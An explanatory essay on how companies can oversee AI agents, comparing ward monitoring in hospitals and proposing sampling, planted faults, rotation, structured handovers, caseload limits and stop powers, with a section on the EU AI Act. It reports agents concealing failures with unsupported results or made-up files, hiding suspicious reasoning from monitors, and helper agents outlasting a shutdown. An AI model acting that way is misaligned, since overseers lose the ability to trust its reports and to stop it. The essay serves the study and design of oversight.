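Hospital staff don't record most of what happens on a ward. If a patient looks greyer than yesterday and nobody writes it down, the next shift won't know. A company that uses AI agents can save every command an agent runs and every file it changes. It can also rerun the agent from any point with one detail changed, as Anthropic did when it investigated its security incidents. But even a complete record can be hard to read. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for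 the Australian government, points out that when several agents share a task, no single log contains all the reasoning behind a decision. The logs also don't contain what an employee wanted unless the employee typed it.

A company can also pause an agent while somebody works out what it is doing. No hospital can do that with a patient.

However, the agent writes much of its own record. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents concealed failures by reporting unsupported results or making up files. An agent's written reasoning doesn't always match what it then does, although Reid and colleagues still consider it one of the best places to look for problems. If developers reward agents for looking good to the monitors, the agents may learn to hide suspicious reasoning, so the report recommends keeping the monitors' scores out of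 training.

Agents also act faster than people can respond. Kaiser's rapid response nurses have three hours to assess a patient after an alert, while an agent can delete a folder before a reviewer has opened the alert. When harm happens that quickly, human review helps only if software holds the action until someone approves it, or if someone can undo it.

Most nurses who answer sensor alerts today learned their job by doing rounds. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Oversight of AI agents may lack such experience from the start, because someone hired only to read flags may never have seen an agent do ordinary work.

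Mitchell and colleagues, two of whom work at the AI company Hugging Face, sum up their worry as "oversight degrades the overseer". They think that people who supervise agents for long enough lose the attention and skill that supervision requires. This claim goes further than their evidence, which comes partly from studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and from personal accounts that include a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post. They also argue that the damage could spread if a company trains its agents on users' approvals, because a tired reviewer who approves anything fluent will teach the agents to be fluent.

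Both publications list many remedies, but neither reports a trial of them. The evidence for the six measures below therefore comes mostly from the hospital and coding studies, and some of it is limited.

### Reading cases that nobody flagged

Reviewers can regularly read a random sample of the cases that the software passed as harmless. In German breast screening, radiologists read all the examinations that software had tagged normal. At Johns Hopkins, nobody rechecked the alarms that monitor watchers dismissed.

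Checking a random sample takes less work than checking every case, but it is much less likely to reveal rare problems. If the true rate of missed problems is *p*, the chance that *n* random cases all turn out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*. After 3,000 clean cases, a company can be fairly confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, but not that it is much lower.

A random check of 3,000 unflagged observations is enough to expose a bad filter. At the first section's two hospitals, which had almost identical queues, such a check would find at least one missed problem about 97% of the time where the filter missed 110 and 27% of the time where it missed ten.

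One person would need 50 hours to check 3,000 observations at a minute each. Checking 3,000 agent transcripts at 20 minutes each would take 1,000 hours, more than half a working year. The reviewer would find nothing wrong in nearly all of them, and might get bored and miss the one case that mattered. A company can find more missed problems in the same hours by sampling heavily from cases that were flagged but then discarded by a later filter, where such problems are more likely.

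AI can also search the unflagged cases, an approach Anthropic has used. But Reid and colleagues warn that systems built on the same model tend to share blind spots, so people should still read a sample of these cases. The sample also shows reviewers what ordinary work looks like, which may be its main value for those who never had a bedside period.

### Planting faults

While random samples test the filter, a company can test its reviewers by planting faults in the queue, as Pistillo and colleagues propose. Mitchell and colleagues call these faults canaries, and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. Reid and colleagues would also reuse real past cases. People with plenty of time first establish the right answer in each case, and the company then compares it with what reviewers decide under their normal workload.

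Planted cases reveal problems well, as they did with Evans and colleagues' radiologists and Anthropic's testers. It is less clear that they make reviewers better. Planting faults makes faults more common in the queue, which might help reviewers notice them but could also lead to more false alarms, as fake targets did in simulated breast screening.

The test also needs a fair number of cases. If a team catches 35 of 50 planted faults, its detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 81%, which is too wide to reveal a modest decline. Somebody has to write all these faults convincingly and make sure nobody acts on them in the real system.

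Mitchell and colleagues concede that this is workplace surveillance. Managers could use the results in performance reviews, and people may start working to pass the test. Reporting only team results would address much of that objection, but then nobody would know which reviewer needed a break.

Planted faults also cover only the kinds of failure that somebody has thought of. Before January 2026, for example, few people would have thought to plant a security exercise whose supposedly fictional target was real.

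### Ordinary work and rotation

Reid and colleagues suggest keeping a proportion of decisions for people, to maintain their skills and engagement. Mitchell and colleagues want people to do the underlying task regularly without AI, so that someone in the organisation still understands the work. Bainbridge similarly proposed that process plant operators could take manual control briefly each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator.

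It matters which ordinary work people keep. A reviewer who writes code by hand will stay a good programmer but won't learn what a normal agent run looks like. To learn that, the reviewer has to use agents, from setting the task to checking the result.

The evidence that doing some ordinary work without AI preserves skill is indirect and not very encouraging. The Polish doctors' unaided detection rate fell even though they kept practising without AI. Whatever the cause, this gives no reason to think that such practice is enough. The airline pilots were weakest at recognising failures, so practice should probably include diagnosing faults as well as routine tasks.

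Keeping work for people is expensive when an agent could do it faster, and hard to defend when the agent would do it better, especially if mistakes hurt someone. A company can limit the harm by choosing tasks whose errors are easy to correct.

With rotation, everyone alternates between ordinary work and exceptions, so nobody handles exceptions all week. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, and shifts for long-running tasks. The main reason to rotate people is to keep them attentive. Anthropic's testers did worse later in a session, but they approved most of the dangerous commands even when fresh, so rest won't make a poor reviewer good. In Sweden's MASAI trial, radiologists alternated between reading with and without AI and showed no obvious loss of skill.

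Reviewers who leave a project take their knowledge of it with them, and their replacements may be at the same disadvantage as a temporary nurse on an unfamiliar ward. Rotating people between jobs on the same project therefore seems better than rotating them between projects. It also requires less training.

### A handover that shows what is missing

Reid and colleagues recommend that agents pass work to each other on a form with fixed fields instead of in free text. In their example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on as a sentence, and the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, so it books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. On a form, the fields for departure airport and cabin class would be empty, so the booking agent would ask for the missing details before booking.

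The same idea works for a case that goes to a person. The form should give the history, what is normal, and what somebody has already ruled out. Suppose a monitor flags an agent that has deleted 10,000 files:

| Field | Entry (invented example) |
|---|---|
| What happened | The agent deleted 10,000 files in four minutes |
| History | On Monday an employee asked it to free up space after an experiment |
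| Normal for this project | Up to 2,000 deletions in a run |
| Already ruled out | Loss of customer data: the folder never held any |
| Not known | Whether the employee wanted to keep last month's results |

A reviewer with this form can settle the case with one phone call, when they might otherwise spend an hour reading the log to find out what to ask.

In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people given more context approved far fewer unsafe requests but took longer. This is the best evidence that more context helps. At Kaiser, the remote nurse and the rapid response nurse go through each case together, but nobody has measured the effect of that conversation.

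A form filled in by the agent can mislead the reviewer more efficiently than a messy log would. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest checking agents' summaries against the raw record of their actions. Even an honest entry under "already ruled out" may discourage a reviewer from looking again. Reviewers can limit anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first opinion one meets, by writing down their own view before they see anyone else's. MASAI's radiologists were similarly told to read the images before looking at the software's marks.

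### A limit that slows the agents

Anthropic's researchers read about 50 cases a week, however many flags the monitors raise. This limits the reviewers' work, but it doesn't restrict the agents, and the other flags go unread. Reid and colleagues propose that the company set a maximum load for each reviewer, which can differ by level of risk. When the work exceeds that load, the company would have to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

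To see whether the limit is right, managers would track how long cases wait, how long reviewers spend on each, how often they overrule the agent, and how many planted errors they catch. Mitchell and colleagues add that falling review times are a warning sign if the approval rate stays the same.

Nobody knows how many agent transcripts a reviewer should be given. The telemetry simulation is little help because transcripts are very different from heart traces. A company could find its own limit by increasing reviewers' load until they start missing more planted faults.

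The limit causes delays. Late software usually does less harm than a hospital turning patients away, but Anthropic's agents already spend most of their time waiting for people, so managers will be under pressure to raise the limit.

A company that limits reviewers' caseloads could meet the limit by making its monitors less sensitive. The queue would look manageable while more problems went unflagged, so the company also needs to check a sample of unflagged cases.

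### Authority to stop an agent

A reviewer who finds a real problem has to be able to act on it. Reid and colleagues list the powers a reviewer needs: to stop an agent, pause a whole workflow, take away the agent's access to tools, undo pending actions, and return the work to people. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it.

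Reviewers who have formal authority to pause a run may still not use it. The telemetry technician in Memphis could have called the cardiac arrest team but didn't. A rule for reviewers should depend only on things they can see, as that hospital's policy does. For example, a company could require them to pause any high-risk run they can't explain within ten minutes.

If an agent has started helper agents and passed work to them, they can keep running after it stops. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown pass down to every helper, and that each helper have a time limit in case the shutdown doesn't reach it. Reviewers also need a safe way to stop an agent partway through a task, since a half-finished change to a database can be worse than a finished one.

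People will hesitate to stop an expensive run if they get the blame for false alarms. They will hesitate even more if their own deadline depends on the run, so Mitchell and colleagues want the reviewer to be someone who doesn't benefit from approving the work.

### A week for ten reviewers

Reviewers also need a job they are willing to do well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which 12 people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science oversaw an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

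Participants were happier looking for the AI's weak points, settling borderline cases, or choosing tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Choosing tests for those reasons may be good for morale, but it is a poor way to find errors. Participants also wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful contribution and contact with colleagues. Faas and colleagues link these wishes to the SMART model from work psychology, in which good work is stimulating, allows mastery and autonomy, involves other people and makes tolerable demands.

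The schedule below combines the six measures for a team of ten who each work 40 hours a week. All the figures are illustrative.

| Activity | Hours per person | Hours for the team | Cases for the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing flags, 40 minutes each | 16 | 160 | 240, of which 12 planted |
| Reading random samples, 20 minutes each | 6 | 60 | 120 unflagged transcripts, 60 discarded flags |
| Ordinary work with agents | 8 | 80 | |
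| Handovers and discussion of hard cases | 4 | 40 | |
| Writing test cases for colleagues, rechecking old decisions | 2 | 20 | |
| Reserve for surges | 4 | 40 | |
| Total | 40 | 400 | 420 |

Each reviewer spends one day a week on ordinary work and reviews six flags on each of the other four days, in two blocks of two hours. If two people are on ordinary work each day, the other eight can review 48 flags. When more than 48 are waiting at the end of the day, low-priority agents pause until the queue shrinks.

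Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over time and changes the system. In this schedule, reviewing flags is mostly real-time work, while reviewing samples and planted cases is systemic. Over 13 weeks the team would see 156 planted cases, enough to estimate its detection rate to within about seven percentage points. Each reviewer would see about 16, too few to assess individual performance. The team would also read 1,560 unflagged transcripts. Even if all of them were clean, the monitors could still be missing problems in one of every 500 transcripts.

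Under this schedule, the ten people review 228 real flags a week, compared with the 600 they could read if they did nothing else. If true flags were spread evenly through the queue, reviewers on the lighter schedule would have to recognise about 2.6 times as large a share of the true flags they read to find as many, which is impossible if overloaded reviewers already catch more than 38%. The schedule therefore makes sense only if the software puts most of the true flags near the top of the queue. The sample of discarded flags is used to test whether it does.

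The result also depends heavily on the 40-minute review time. If a proper review took three hours, the team would get through only 53 flags. The schedule also leaves nights and weekends uncovered. Kaiser found with its nurses that keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 4.2 full-time staff, which would be almost half the team. A company with only ten reviewers would probably need software that stops a suspicious agent at night and holds it until morning.

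### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of July 2026, companies that supply such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

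- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition at a distance, before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

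Of the measures discussed here, Article 14 clearly requires only the power to stop the system. It doesn't limit caseloads or require anyone to test whether overseers catch errors. Awareness of automation bias is also weak protection. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of developers knew they had become less careful with permission requests.

These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as sorting job applications or scoring credit. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

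One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month.

Article 14 will probably not cover most of the people who review AI agents. The high-risk uses in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include exam scoring, recruitment and robot-assisted surgery, but not writing software or running AI research. A coding agent would come under the rules only if somebody used it for a high-risk purpose.

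### Does careful review use up the savings?

Organisations usually automate work to save money. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) cites a UK government review that put the unrealised savings from fully digitising public services at more than £45 billion a year, with AI as a central means of achieving them. Critics can reasonably ask how much of those savings would remain if people had to check the AI's work properly.

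The time AI saves depends on how long checking takes and how much of its work people check. Suppose an official needs 60 minutes to write a report and 45 minutes to check one that AI has written. Checking every report saves only 15 minutes per report. Checking one in five saves an average of 51 minutes per report, but the other four go out unread.

Reid and colleagues would have automatic rules handle actions that are low-risk and easy to reverse, and have people review those that are unfamiliar, have serious effects or can't be undone. This is sensible as long as the rules can identify risky actions, but an everyday command such as `cargo build` would probably count as low-risk even when an attacker has tampered with a library it uses.

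In the MASAI breast screening trial, a radiologist still read every examination, but the total reading workload fell greatly. Careful human review can therefore be compatible with a much smaller workload, at least where each check takes about a minute. Ward sensors, however, add work if nurses keep doing all their manual checks.

Mitchell and colleagues disagree with people who expect the problem to fade as users get used to agents, much as they got used to search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. They also don't accept that aligning AI better with what people want will make oversight unnecessary, partly because different users want conflicting things.

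For AI companies, the objection that human review reduces the savings from AI is weakest when the review is selective. In an organisation of 1,000 people, a team of ten reviewers would be 1% of the staff, however much work the agents did. Reading everything the agents produced would require more reviewers as their output grew.

The objection is strongest where each case can seriously harm someone and checking takes nearly as long as doing the work. Relins and Birks think policing is in a similar position. They argue that human review relies on assumptions that don't hold for general-purpose AI, and they recommend that police pause operational use of it until there is adequate evidence that it is safe. In such cases, AI may never have produced real savings, because the apparent savings depended on nobody checking its work.
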